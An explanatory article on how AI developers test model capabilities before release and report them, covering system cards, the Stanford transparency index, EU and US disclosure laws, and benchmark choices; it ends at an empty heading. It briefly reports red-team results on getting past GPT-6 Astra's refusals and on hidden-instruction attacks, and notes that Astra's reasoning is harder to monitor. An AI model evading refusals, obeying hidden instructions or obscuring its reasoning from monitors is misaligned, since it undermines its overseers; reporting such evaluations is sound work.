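# How AI developers test a model's capabilities before release and report the results

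## What is a capability evaluation before release, and where are its results published?

Before an AI company releases a new model, its staff test what the model can do, which is called capability evaluation. They give it math problems, software to repair, charts to read and office tasks to complete on a simulated desktop. They count the successes and publish some of the percentages on release day. At that point, outsiders have little other information about the model's abilities, apart from praise from a few customers who had early access.

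A capability, in this sense, is something a model can reliably do when someone has set it up and prompted it to do it. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin define this more precisely, saying that a model can do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they take no view on whether a model is an agent. On this account, a refusal is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the model may not have "tried". For example, in *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch post for the model of that name, OpenAI left two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, out of three life-science tests because they refuse most of the questions. Harding and Sharadin define "the model" as the trained network alone, the function that turns a list of text fragments into scores for the next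 fragment, and treat everything wrapped around it as test conditions. They admit that this choice is largely a convention. Nobody can test the bare network in conversation, so every published result is for the network plus some wrapping.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. A task can be a single question or a job of several hours. The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether an answer counts as correct, and in the simplest case the score is the share of tasks passed. Grading can be wrong if the answer key is wrong. For example, one question in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark written by experts, asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, but in *Lecture 12* of a course on training language models, Nathan Lambert points out that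 oganesson is probably a solid, probably reactive, and exists only because physicists made about five atoms of it.

The harness is the software around the model in a test. It supplies the prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules, and changing the harness alone can change a score substantially. The effort setting controls how much computation the model may use for reasoning before it answers. More effort usually, but not always, improves the score. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 corrects the setting at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, from "max" to "high".

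### From candidate model to published number

Testing starts long before there is a finished model. Developers compare benchmark results to choose their training data mix, their training settings and the version they ship. Lambert, who has trained open models himself, says labs guide development with about fifty prioritized evaluations and report a public subset at the end, though he gives no source for the number. Labs want internal tests with low noise so that they can tell two training runs apart, while the public wants a fair estimate of ability. Published scores may not provide one, because a lab may have spent months raising a score before anyone outside sees it, and outsiders cannot tell which benchmarks the lab worked to improve and which it kept aside as a check.

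Anthropic saves "snapshots" of a model during training and, unless it notes otherwise, reports results from the final one. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, the numbers that training produces, but differ in their filters. Fable 5, which anyone can use, has added filters that detect requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. When they do, an older model answers instead in Anthropic's own apps. Mythos 5 goes to vetted partners with the relevant filters lifted. Anthropic tests whichever of the two suits the question and marks which one it used. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, objects that a score without the filters describes a model the public can't use, while a score with them can become outdated because Anthropic can retune the filters at any time. Both objections seem right, and Anthropic's labels solve only the first.

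Then the company runs the chosen version through the benchmarks it means to publish. Agentic benchmarks, in which the model acts over many steps with tools such as a terminal or a browser, are expensive to run. Lambert cites an estimate of more than $100,000 for a thorough run of a modern suite. OpenAI ran its models in a research environment or through its API, its interface for programmers, and warns that ChatGPT may behave slightly differently because its prompts and tools differ. Reporting scores for rival models costs less. Anthropic generally takes them from the rivals' own publications or from public leaderboards, and runs some tests itself.

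Developers usually publish the write-up and the launch table together, and corrections follow. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. On September 22, according to the change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company replaced the model's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. Anthropic corrected labels and a description in its Fable 5 card. Two days after publication, it relabeled figures in three sections that said "Mythos" instead of "Fable". Two weeks later, Anthropic (2026) withdrew its description of a grading change on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, because the published runs had not yet included that change. Outsiders would have had trouble catching this error because it could not be detected from the scores.

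### The four release documents

Developers publish their results in model cards, system cards, technical reports and launch posts. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a short record of what a trained model is for and how well it works under different conditions, such as for different demographic groups. Their worked examples were small, single-purpose systems, such as a detector of smiles in photographs, and they intended the cards for people deciding whether to use a model. Models offered for download still come with model cards. Lambert mentions those for the Chinese Qwen models, which include advice on settings that affect the score. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a website of brief model summaries, is also close to the original idea. For each model, Anthropic (2026) lists a description, acceptable uses, types of input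 and training data, but under "Benchmarked Capabilities" it only refers readers to Section 8 of the system card.

A system card covers the model together with the safeguards and products around it. Its main readers are safety researchers, policy staff, and some journalists and customers. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, which was mostly about risks. System cards have since become much longer, and Anthropic's card for Fable 5 has more than 300 pages. Its capability chapter covers about fifty benchmarks in 56 pages, and the chapter on alignment (whether the model behaves as its makers intend) is twice as long.

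Researchers write technical reports for other researchers. A report describes a model's architecture, data and training recipe, and uses benchmark tables as evidence that the recipe works. Teams that give their models away favor this form. One example is the Olmo 3 report, from a project Lambert worked on. Companies that sell access to their models tend to disclose less about how they built them. Anthropic's 300-page card covers training data and process in under a page.

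The launch post is for buyers and the press, and it is partly an advertisement. OpenAI opens its post for Astra by calling it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", quotes pleased customers, and announces a new result that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 186 of each other, where the best earlier bound was 240. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Such feats are real evidence of ability, but the reader does not learn what else the company tried. Launch posts can also include unflattering numbers. Far down its page, OpenAI lists Astra's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, as 61.2 points, behind three Claude models with 62.1, 63.1 and 65.7.

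For example, OpenAI published Astra's results in a launch post and a system card. The launch post has forty rows of scores, on computer use, professional work, coding, mathematics, science, health, cybersecurity, alignment, long documents and abstract puzzles. Other results appear only in the system card, including how Astra handles difficult requests drawn from real use, how it treats users under 18 in six categories, how often attackers can get past its refusals, and how well it resists instructions hidden in web pages and files (its success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%). The card also reports a small decline in how Astra handles hateful requests that combine text and images, which OpenAI judged to be consistent with chance. The card's table of attacks on the model's refusals includes 95% confidence intervals, which none of the forty launch rows have. Both documents include the unfavorable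 finding that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

### Capability tests and danger tests

System cards report both ordinary capability tests and tests for dangerous capabilities. Ordinary capability results help customers choose a model and help the company sell it. Tests for dangerous capabilities help the company decide whether it can release the model, and with what protections. The company compares the findings with thresholds in its own safety policy.

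A developer can present the same skill as an achievement in its launch post and as a hazard in its system card. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on it, against 78.5% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's launch post lists it among the benchmarks on which Astra has no room left to improve. In the system card, OpenAI treats the skill as a hazard and concludes that Astra has reached the "Critical" level of the company's policy, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company therefore isolated the model more strictly, encrypted its stored copies and monitored all internal use. Because a high danger score leads to extra safeguards, while a high capability score helps promote the model, a developer has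 less reason to look hard for dangerous capabilities.

Danger tests also end in a judgment, unlike capability tests, which end in a number. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons, but decided that it fell short of the threshold for novel ones, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a later card, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the equivalent decision but complains that Anthropic never made clear what higher number would have changed it. The complaint is fair, because publishing the scores doesn't let anyone check the decision if the threshold has no number.

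Sometimes the two kinds of result end up in one table. On the product page Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the rows for cybersecurity and protein design give the scores of Mythos 5.2. A customer who reads 76.3% on CyScenarioBench there is looking at a version that requires a separate application. (The footnote adds that each lab's score on this benchmark comes from different tasks, so the row doesn't support a comparison between labs either.)

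### Who relies on the scores

The press repeats developers' results, often on the same day. The Decoder reported that Fable 5 "hits 80.3%" on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, beneath a chart supplied by Anthropic. Competitors also reuse the results, and the figures do not always match. In September, OpenAI reported a score of 64.6% for Astra on Terminal-Bench Science 0.1. In November, Anthropic listed the same model at 68.1% on the same version of the benchmark and did not explain the difference in the notes under its table.

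Large buyers can use their own benchmarks, as do the trading firm Jane Street and the software company Cognition, both quoted in OpenAI's launch post. Smaller buyers mostly have only the published table of scores, which may not help them much. When Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, Lambert found the differences in headline scores tiny and no help in choosing between the models. Researchers use the scores to follow the field's progress, and governments want them too. Harding and Sharadin cite British and American calls from 2023 for better ways to measure what models can do, and some laws now require developers to disclose part of this information. Governments can also run their own tests, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it tested Mythos 5 on cybersecurity.

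### One row of a results table

OSWorld is a benchmark in which a model operates a computer desktop to finish everyday tasks. This is its row in OpenAI's launch table for Astra, turned on its side and with the blanks moved to the end:

| Model | OSWorld 2.0 (v2026.08.08, offline set, partial score) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | - |
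| Claude Fable 5 | - |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | - |

The label is more specific than most. It gives a dated version, less than four weeks old at launch, so readers should not compare these figures with scores on other versions. "Offline set" means the subset of tasks that work without internet access. "Partial score" means that a model earns credit for part of a task, so 72.6% is not the share of tasks that Astra finished. The row omits that share and the number of tasks.

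According to a note under the tables, scores are "the maximum at any effort". OpenAI kept the best result across the effort settings, which can raise a model's score slightly by luck, and the row doesn't show which setting produced it. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI's simulations put the time per task at roughly 40 minutes for Astra's 72.6% and roughly 75 minutes for Sol's 65.7%. The difference in time may matter more to a buyer than the seven-point difference in score.

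The numbers also come from different testers. OpenAI tested its own two models, while the benchmark's authors produced the Opus 5 figure by running Claude models under the official settings. Astra leads Opus 5 by 2.4 points, but the row gives no margin of error, number of runs or description of the harness, so a reader can't tell how much of that lead is due to the model.

A dash in the table means only that OpenAI printed no score. A footnote gives the likely reason for Fable 5.1's dash. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model had come out two days before Astra's launch, and OpenAI notes that Anthropic used modified tasks and grading in it, so there may not yet have been a score under the official settings. In November Anthropic published results for the next edition, OSWorld 2.1, again on the offline set with partial credit. Astra scored 79.5%, and Fable 5.1, the strongest Claude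 model on general release when OpenAI printed its table, scored 83.5%.

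## What are developers required or expected to disclose about capabilities?

No law in the European Union, California or New York required OpenAI to publish Astra's OSWorld score or state how many runs produced it. The AI laws in those places mostly address severe risks. Companies publish general capability scores because the scores help sell models, and because they have made loosely worded promises to governments to report what their models can do. A group of academics grades companies' disclosures against its own, much more detailed standard, but has no power over the companies.

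### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and several other universities have graded the companies that make foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many uses. They grade each company on 100 indicators, which are yes-or-no questions about what it discloses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) graded 13 companies, each on its flagship model as of about May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. The results may not hold for the documents companies publish with their 2026 models.

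The team approached 23 companies. Seven wrote reports on themselves, and the team compiled reports on six others from public documents, with an AI agent helping in the search. The other ten are missing, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. Two researchers independently scored each company 0 or 1 on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. This is good agreement, but some of it would be expected by chance. Companies earned about 31 points in 100 in the first round, and two people assigning points at random at that rate would agree about 57% of the time. The 89.4% also covers all 100 indicators, most of which have nothing to do with capabilities.

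Companies could then contest their scores, and they gained 9.7 points on average by doing so. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend heavily on how much effort a company puts into its answers.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports as its main finding that the average total fell from 58 points in 2024 to 41. Some of that fall probably comes from a harder test, since the researchers wrote 55 of the 100 indicators anew for this edition and left only nine unchanged. The set of companies also changed. But seven of the nine companies graded in both years scored lower, and some companies clearly withhold information they used to publish. OpenAI, for example, stopped naming its computing provider.

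Stanford CRFM's home page for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) presents the December 2025 edition as the current one. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper on that edition in 2026, so a citation to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) refers to the same edition.

### The four capability indicators

Four of the index's 100 indicators concern capabilities. A company earns the taxonomy point by listing the capabilities it specifically optimized for in post-training, the later stage of training in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and do particular kinds of work. It earns the evaluation point by testing the model before release and publishing the results along with the model. The reproducibility point requires open-source code and prompts that let an outsider repeat all of the company's capability evaluations, though the code need not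 be what the company ran internally. For the train-test overlap point, the company must report, for every evaluation, how much of the test was also in the training data, and outline how it measured this. The index covers the use of outside testers under risks, not capabilities.

The 2023 and 2024 editions gave a company a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". Wan and colleagues tightened the rule because it rewarded useless answers, such as describing a language model as capable of "text generation". Every language model generates text, so this description doesn't distinguish between models, and it's hard to imagine a test result that would contradict it. A list of the capabilities the developer trained for is more useful because a reader can compare it with the published results and look for gaps. Because such a list records what the company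 was aiming for, it would leave out a skill the model picked up unintentionally and could include one that post-training failed to produce.

The evaluation rule is looser than it sounds. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* includes the full notes for graders, which require "precise quantifications of the model's behavior" in relation to the capabilities in the taxonomy but don't define "precise". The notes require one significant figure for the size of the training data and two for its mix of languages, but they set no level of precision, number of test questions or margin of error for capabilities. In practice, a percentage on a named benchmark is enough. The sample answer supplied to companies names one benchmark for each of four capabilities but gives no scores.

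The team's 2023 notes for the first edition, reused in 2024, defined a rigorous evaluation as a precise quantification of the model's behavior in relation to its capabilities. The team gave average accuracy on a benchmark as an example and assumed that standard, broad benchmarks would usually be enough.

None of the three editions requires a company to report results for every capability it lists. Under the 2023 notes, a company earned the point for clear evaluations of "multiple" capabilities, and the 2025 notes accept any clear evaluation of multiple capabilities even if it is "potentially incomplete". For risks, the 2025 notes require evaluations of a majority of those the company lists. A company that lists ten risks and ten capabilities would therefore have to test at least six of the risks, but could presumably earn the capabilities point by testing two capabilities.

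Graders also gave the evaluation point to companies with no acceptable taxonomy, so they could not have checked those companies' results against one. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic objects to the wording, saying "it is not clear how we are supposed to delineate" between capabilities it optimized for and others. The objection seems fair, but the graders awarded the point anyway. The point therefore shows only that a company published some benchmark results with its model, not how much of the model's range they cover.

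### Which companies earned which points

Twelve of the 13 companies earned the evaluation point, seven the taxonomy point, two the reproducibility point and none the train-test overlap point. Wan and colleagues give each company's capability score as a percentage and a count for each indicator, which together determine every cell of the following table. Stanford CRFM (2025) is the source for which reports the companies wrote and which the index team wrote.

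| Company and model | Report written by | Taxonomy | Evaluation | Code and prompts | Overlap | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs, Jamba-1.6 | company | yes | yes | yes | no | 75% |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | company | yes | yes | yes | no | 75% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | index team | yes | yes | no | no | 50% |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | company | yes | yes | no | no | 50% |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | index team | yes | yes | no | no | 50% |
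| Meta, Llama 4 | company | yes | yes | no | no | 50% |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | company | yes | yes | no | no | 50% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | index team | no | yes | no | no | 25% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | company | no | yes | no | no | 25% |
| Mistral, Mistral Medium 3 | index team | no | yes | no | no | 25% |
| OpenAI, o3 | company | no | yes | no | no | 25% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | index team | no | yes | no | no | 25% |
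| Midjourney, Midjourney V7 | index team | no | no | no | no | 0% |

Midjourney, which makes images, is the only company without the evaluation point, and only AI21 Labs and IBM released code and prompts. Any other company that scored 50% must therefore have earned its second point for a taxonomy, and AI21 Labs and IBM must also have earned the taxonomy point to reach 75%. That makes seven companies with taxonomies, which matches the published count. Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned only the evaluation point.

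Three of the best-known laboratories did worse here than Alibaba or Meta. Whether a company releases its model's weights explains much of the difference. The five companies with downloadable flagship models earned 12 of their 20 possible capability points, while the eight with closed models earned 9 of 32. All five open developers disclosed what they had optimized for, compared with two of the eight closed ones. The reason may be that open models often come with technical reports, which tend to name the skills the developers were after. This is only a guess, and it fits Meta poorly, since Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

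The taxonomy point can depend on a fine distinction. In an answer in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google says post-training improved all capabilities and lists specific gains in code, factuality, long context, multilinguality, audio, video and agentic use. Google also gave scores on a dozen benchmarks that match this list fairly well. The graders withheld the taxonomy point because Google had described where the model improved, not what the company had optimized for. They applied their rule consistently, but a reader who wants to know what Google was working on learns almost as much from this answer as from an acceptable one.

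Conversely, a company can earn points by writing good answers for the index, even if customers wouldn't find the information in its model card. Wan and colleagues note that almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the sample answers they had sent out.

The graders who gave OpenAI its evaluation point checked whether results existed but did not audit them. The first number in the company's answer was 71% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. According to the passage quoted from the system card, that score belonged to a "helpful-only" version of o3, which lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests and was not available to customers. Another number, 98.7%, measured how well a safety monitor caught dangerous biology requests, which isn't a capability of the model. OpenAI probably still deserved the point, because its answer also included results on general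 knowledge questions in 13 languages.

On reproducibility, Anthropic answered that it uses publicly available standard benchmarks. This would probably have been enough in 2023, because under that year's notes, results on standard benchmarks counted as reproducible. The 2025 graders did not award the point because Anthropic had added its own instructions to the prompts for Tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and someone running the public version without them could get a different score. OpenAI pointed to two public code repositories, but these did not cover all the evaluations it had reported.

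Every company scored zero for disclosing train-test overlap, but the scoring is all or nothing, so a company that published the overlap for half of its benchmarks would score the same as one that had never checked for it. The scores therefore support no stronger claim than the one Wan and colleagues make, that no company "adequately" discloses overlap.

Companies do very well at publishing capability results compared with the rest of the index, but only four of the 13 published risk evaluations with their models. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability scores help a company sell its product, while risk results could be used against it in court. If they are right, companies will keep publishing scores even if no law requires it, but the sales incentive gives them little reason to publish the details needed to check them.

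### Promises to governments

Governments have asked developers for information about capabilities, mostly through voluntary commitments. Fortune (2025) describes two that Google made. Under a G7 code of conduct, companies tell the public what their advanced systems can do, what their limitations are, and which uses are suitable or unsuitable. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies made similar promises and also agreed to be open about how they assess risks. As Fortune reports them, the commitments don't specify benchmarks or a standard of evidence, so a company might meet them with a paragraph of description.

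Google may not have met even this loose standard in spring 2025, when it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public without a model card. Fortune called this an apparent violation of the promises. A spokesperson for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, replied that the model had undergone "pre-release testing", but the promises were about public disclosure. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported that the card appeared three weeks after the release, which Google had labeled a "preview", and that one AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

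Google still earned the index's evaluation point for Gemini 2.5, although the indicator requires results "concurrent with release". In explaining the score, the graders mentioned the large number of evaluations but not the dates.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires a lot of documentation, most of which goes to regulators. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose AI model (roughly the Act's term for a foundation model) must keep technical documentation, including how it tested the model and the results. It must give this on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must document their evaluation methods and results in more detail. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than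 10^25 computing operations.

Companies that build the model into their own products are entitled to enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. The minimum list in Annex XII of the Act includes the model's intended tasks, its input and output types, and its license, but not benchmark scores. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both of these documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

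Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content used for training, but it lets them choose which capability results to make public. EU officials can request the general test results of a model sold in Europe.

Thirteen independent experts, including Rishi Bommasani, who leads the transparency index, wrote the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. The Code can't require more public disclosure than the Act does, so signatories are only "encouraged to consider whether the documented information can be disclosed" to the public. Its safety chapter requires signatories that develop systemic-risk models to send the AI Office a report on each model's capabilities and risks. They have to publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive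 commercial information.

Companies that signed the Code, counting xAI, which signed only part of it, scored 11.2 points higher on the whole index than those that did not. On capabilities, however, the eight signatories earned 12 of 32 possible points (38%), while the five others earned 9 of 20 (45%). The gap means little with so few companies, and the Code appeared too late to affect the 2025 scores. Wan and colleagues expect the Act to make developers more open about training data, the only subject on which it requires a public document, but they make no such prediction about capabilities.

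These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict the model's sale, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers could give regulators independent capability results, but the Act doesn't require them to publish any.

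### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Unlike the European law, it is mainly about public documents. It covers "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys such a model. The report must list the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A system card or model card that includes all this information can serve as the report.

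Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of several specified ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon.

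A company can therefore comply without publishing any scores for mathematics, coding or office work. Some capability results may still be published, because a risk assessment can include a benchmark of hacking skill. But the law requires only summaries, and it doesn't specify what information companies must publish with a score so that readers can interpret it.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that bring it close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Like California's law, the act focuses on severe harm, and it creates no general duty to publish capability scores.

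California's law would probably prevent Google from repeating its three-week delay with a new frontier model. Google might argue that a preview isn't a deployment, since the law exempts access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, but this would be hard to defend for a preview open to the general public. If the argument failed, Google would have to publish a list of intended uses and a summary of risks, though the benchmark table would still be optional.

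### Model variants

A document published on time can still leave unclear which model it describes. The title of one of OpenAI's 2026 system cards, *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, doesn't mention GPT-5.4 Pro, another variant in the same family. Someone choosing Pro needs to know which of the card's results apply to it. If Pro were the same network with more computation for each answer, the findings on refusals might apply reasonably well. The capability scores would be less certain to apply, because extra computation can change them, and they are probably why a customer would pay for Pro.

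California's law and the transparency index do little to make developers report results for every variant or effort setting. The law's disclosure duty applies to a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, and a developer could argue that a higher effort setting is neither. The index grades only one flagship model per company, so a company would not lose a point for leaving out a variant.

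## Which benchmarks do developers report, and how do they choose them?

Neither the laws nor the transparency index names a benchmark that developers must use, so each company picks its own. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) counted 231 different benchmarks in the 2025 announcements of 139 models from 11 developers. Most of those benchmarks appeared in only one company's announcements.

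### What developers highlighted in 2025

The researchers chose developers that ranked high on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes, and that appeared on Stanford's list of notable models. Seven are Western (the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). For each model, the researchers read the main announcement and recorded every benchmark it mentioned. They found none for 27 of the 139 models. They treated variants of a test as one benchmark and, in the analysis, counted different sizes of a model as one release.

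Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of releases. If developers chose benchmarks independently, two releases picked at random would both include it about 22% of the time. The tenth most common, a translated general-knowledge exam called MMMLU, appeared in 24.5% of releases, and the fifteenth appeared in 16.0%.

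Baack and colleagues ranked the benchmarks by popularity. They multiplied the number of developers that highlighted a benchmark by the number of releases that highlighted it, then took the square root. This stops a company with many releases from pushing its favorite test to the top. A test that one company highlights in 25 releases scores 5, while a test that four companies highlight in 25 releases in total scores 10. AIME 2025 came first, followed by GPQA Diamond (science questions written to be hard to answer with a web search) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). MMMU, which has college-level questions with images, was sixth, and SWE-bench Verified was seventh.

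Western and Chinese developers favored different benchmarks. MMMU ranked second among Western companies and 30th among Chinese ones, while LiveCodeBench ranked sixth among Western companies and first among Chinese ones. Someone comparing a Chinese model with a Western one therefore had fewer shared scores than the overall ranking suggests.

Some of this variation is harmless. The dataset includes models that produce images, audio or video, and a video generator wouldn't be expected to report the same tests as a coding model. Developers also had little time to adopt benchmarks released late in the year. And the researchers read only announcements, not the model cards and technical reports where developers publish many more scores. The 63.2% reflects what companies choose to advertise, and their full release documents may overlap more.

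Baack and colleagues also sorted the benchmarks into eight broad categories and 22 narrower ones, based on the ability that each benchmark's creators say it measures. One of the three researchers did the sorting and the other two reviewed it, so nobody knows how often independent sorters would have agreed. This weakens the findings about kinds of ability, but not the counts above.

The clearest of those findings is a shift toward agentic tests. All 12 benchmarks for strategic planning dated from 2025, as did 7 of the 13 for coordinating tools. Mathematics had more benchmarks from 2024 (14) than from 2025 (8). During 2025, announcements featured mathematics, coding and general reasoning less often and agentic abilities more often. The researchers misdate SWE-bench Verified, which they call by far the most adopted benchmark published in 2025. OpenAI released it in August 2024 (*Introducing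 SWE-bench Verified*). The error undermines what they say about how fast new benchmarks spread, but it doesn't affect the agentic trend, since it concerns a single coding test.

Companies also write more of the tests than they used to. Of the benchmark authors in the dataset, 43.9% work in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares are 49.3% and 33.0%, and among the 2025 benchmarks that Western developers highlighted, industry's share is 64.5%. These are percentages of individual authors, so Humanity's Last Exam, with hundreds of authors, affects them far more than a test with five. The older benchmarks in the sample are also just those that developers still found useful in 2025, so the comparison is only a rough measure of change. In 36 cases, a developer tested its own model on a benchmark it had fully or partly created. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own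 benchmarks.

Developers also disagree about what a given benchmark measures. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the releases that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. xAI first called it coding and later "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba put it under headings such as "text" and "post-training". The 53.7% figure probably makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because programming problems require reasoning and a heading like "text" may only be a way to divide up a long table. xAI's later label is harder to defend because it describes a selling point of the model, not something the test measures.

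### Release tables in late 2026

A year later, OpenAI's forty-row launch table for GPT-6 Astra included only two of the 15 most popular benchmarks of 2025, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. It left out AIME, MMMU and every version of SWE-bench. Baack and colleagues found no benchmark for bias, harm or safety in any 2025 announcement, but the Astra table had six rows on alignment. OpenAI included a rival's score in only one of those six.

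Anthropic published a shorter table with Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, counted fourteen benchmarks, including AutomationBench (business workflows), the Remote Labor Index (the kind of jobs freelancers do) and a test of simulated robotics. The third-party site Agentpedia lists scores for the earlier Fable 5 on two tests of reading professional documents (GDP.pdf and OfficeQA Pro) and two tests of using many software tools (Toolathlon and MCP Atlas).

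The table below shows some of the two companies' results side by side. A dash in the third column means the benchmark is not among Astra's forty rows, and a dash in the last column means OpenAI reported no Claude score.

| Benchmark | Kind | GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI | Claude, with model and publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | text | 96.0% | 93.7% (Fable 5.1, OpenAI) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | text, some images | 57.2% | 65.0% (Fable 5.1, OpenAI) |
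| MRCR v2, longest documents | text | 96.3% | - |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | multimodal | 92.7% | 87.3% (Fable 5, OpenAI) |
| OpenScore String Quartets | multimodal | 0.84 | - |
| GDP.pdf | multimodal | - | 29.8% (Fable 5, Anthropic) |
| OfficeQA Pro | multimodal | - | 57.9% (Fable 5, Anthropic) |
| AutomationBench | agentic | 41.4% | 51.4% (Fable 5.2, Anthropic) |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | agentic | 64.6% | 52.6% (Fable 5.1, OpenAI) |
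| OSWorld | agentic, multimodal | 72.6% (version 2.0) | 83.5% (Fable 5.1, version 2.1, Anthropic) |
| FrontierCode | agentic | 53.3% (version 1.1, main set) | 49.1% (Fable 5.2, version 2.0, Anthropic) |
| Remote Labor Index | agentic | - | 41.3% (Fable 5.2, Anthropic) |
| Simulated robotics | agentic | - | 64.9% (Fable 5.2, Anthropic) |

Both companies have published their own results on AutomationBench, Terminal-Bench Science, OSWorld and FrontierCode. They also share BenchCAD and two hacking tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.1 in September. Nearly all the shared tests are agentic. Scores on the same benchmark aren't always comparable, though, because versions can differ. FrontierCode, like OSWorld, changed version between September and November.

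OpenAI changed its selection just as fast. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), the company highlighted six benchmarks for its November models. Agents' Last Exam, Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 and an earlier version of FrontierCode had been in the September table, eleven weeks before. The Vals Science Index, LifeVal and a legal test called Harvey LAB-AA were new.

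Missing scores limit how useful the tables are for comparing developers. OpenAI gave no score for any rival in 13 of the 40 rows in Astra's table. Those rows cover three life-science tests, two tests on long documents, two on hacking, five on alignment and one on reading string quartets from sheet music. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has a score in only eight rows. In Anthropic's table, Vonk found a dash for GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon in seven of the 14 rows. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic included a Chinese model, so a buyer considering a free open-weight alternative needs another source for that comparison.

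### Reasons for adding or dropping a benchmark

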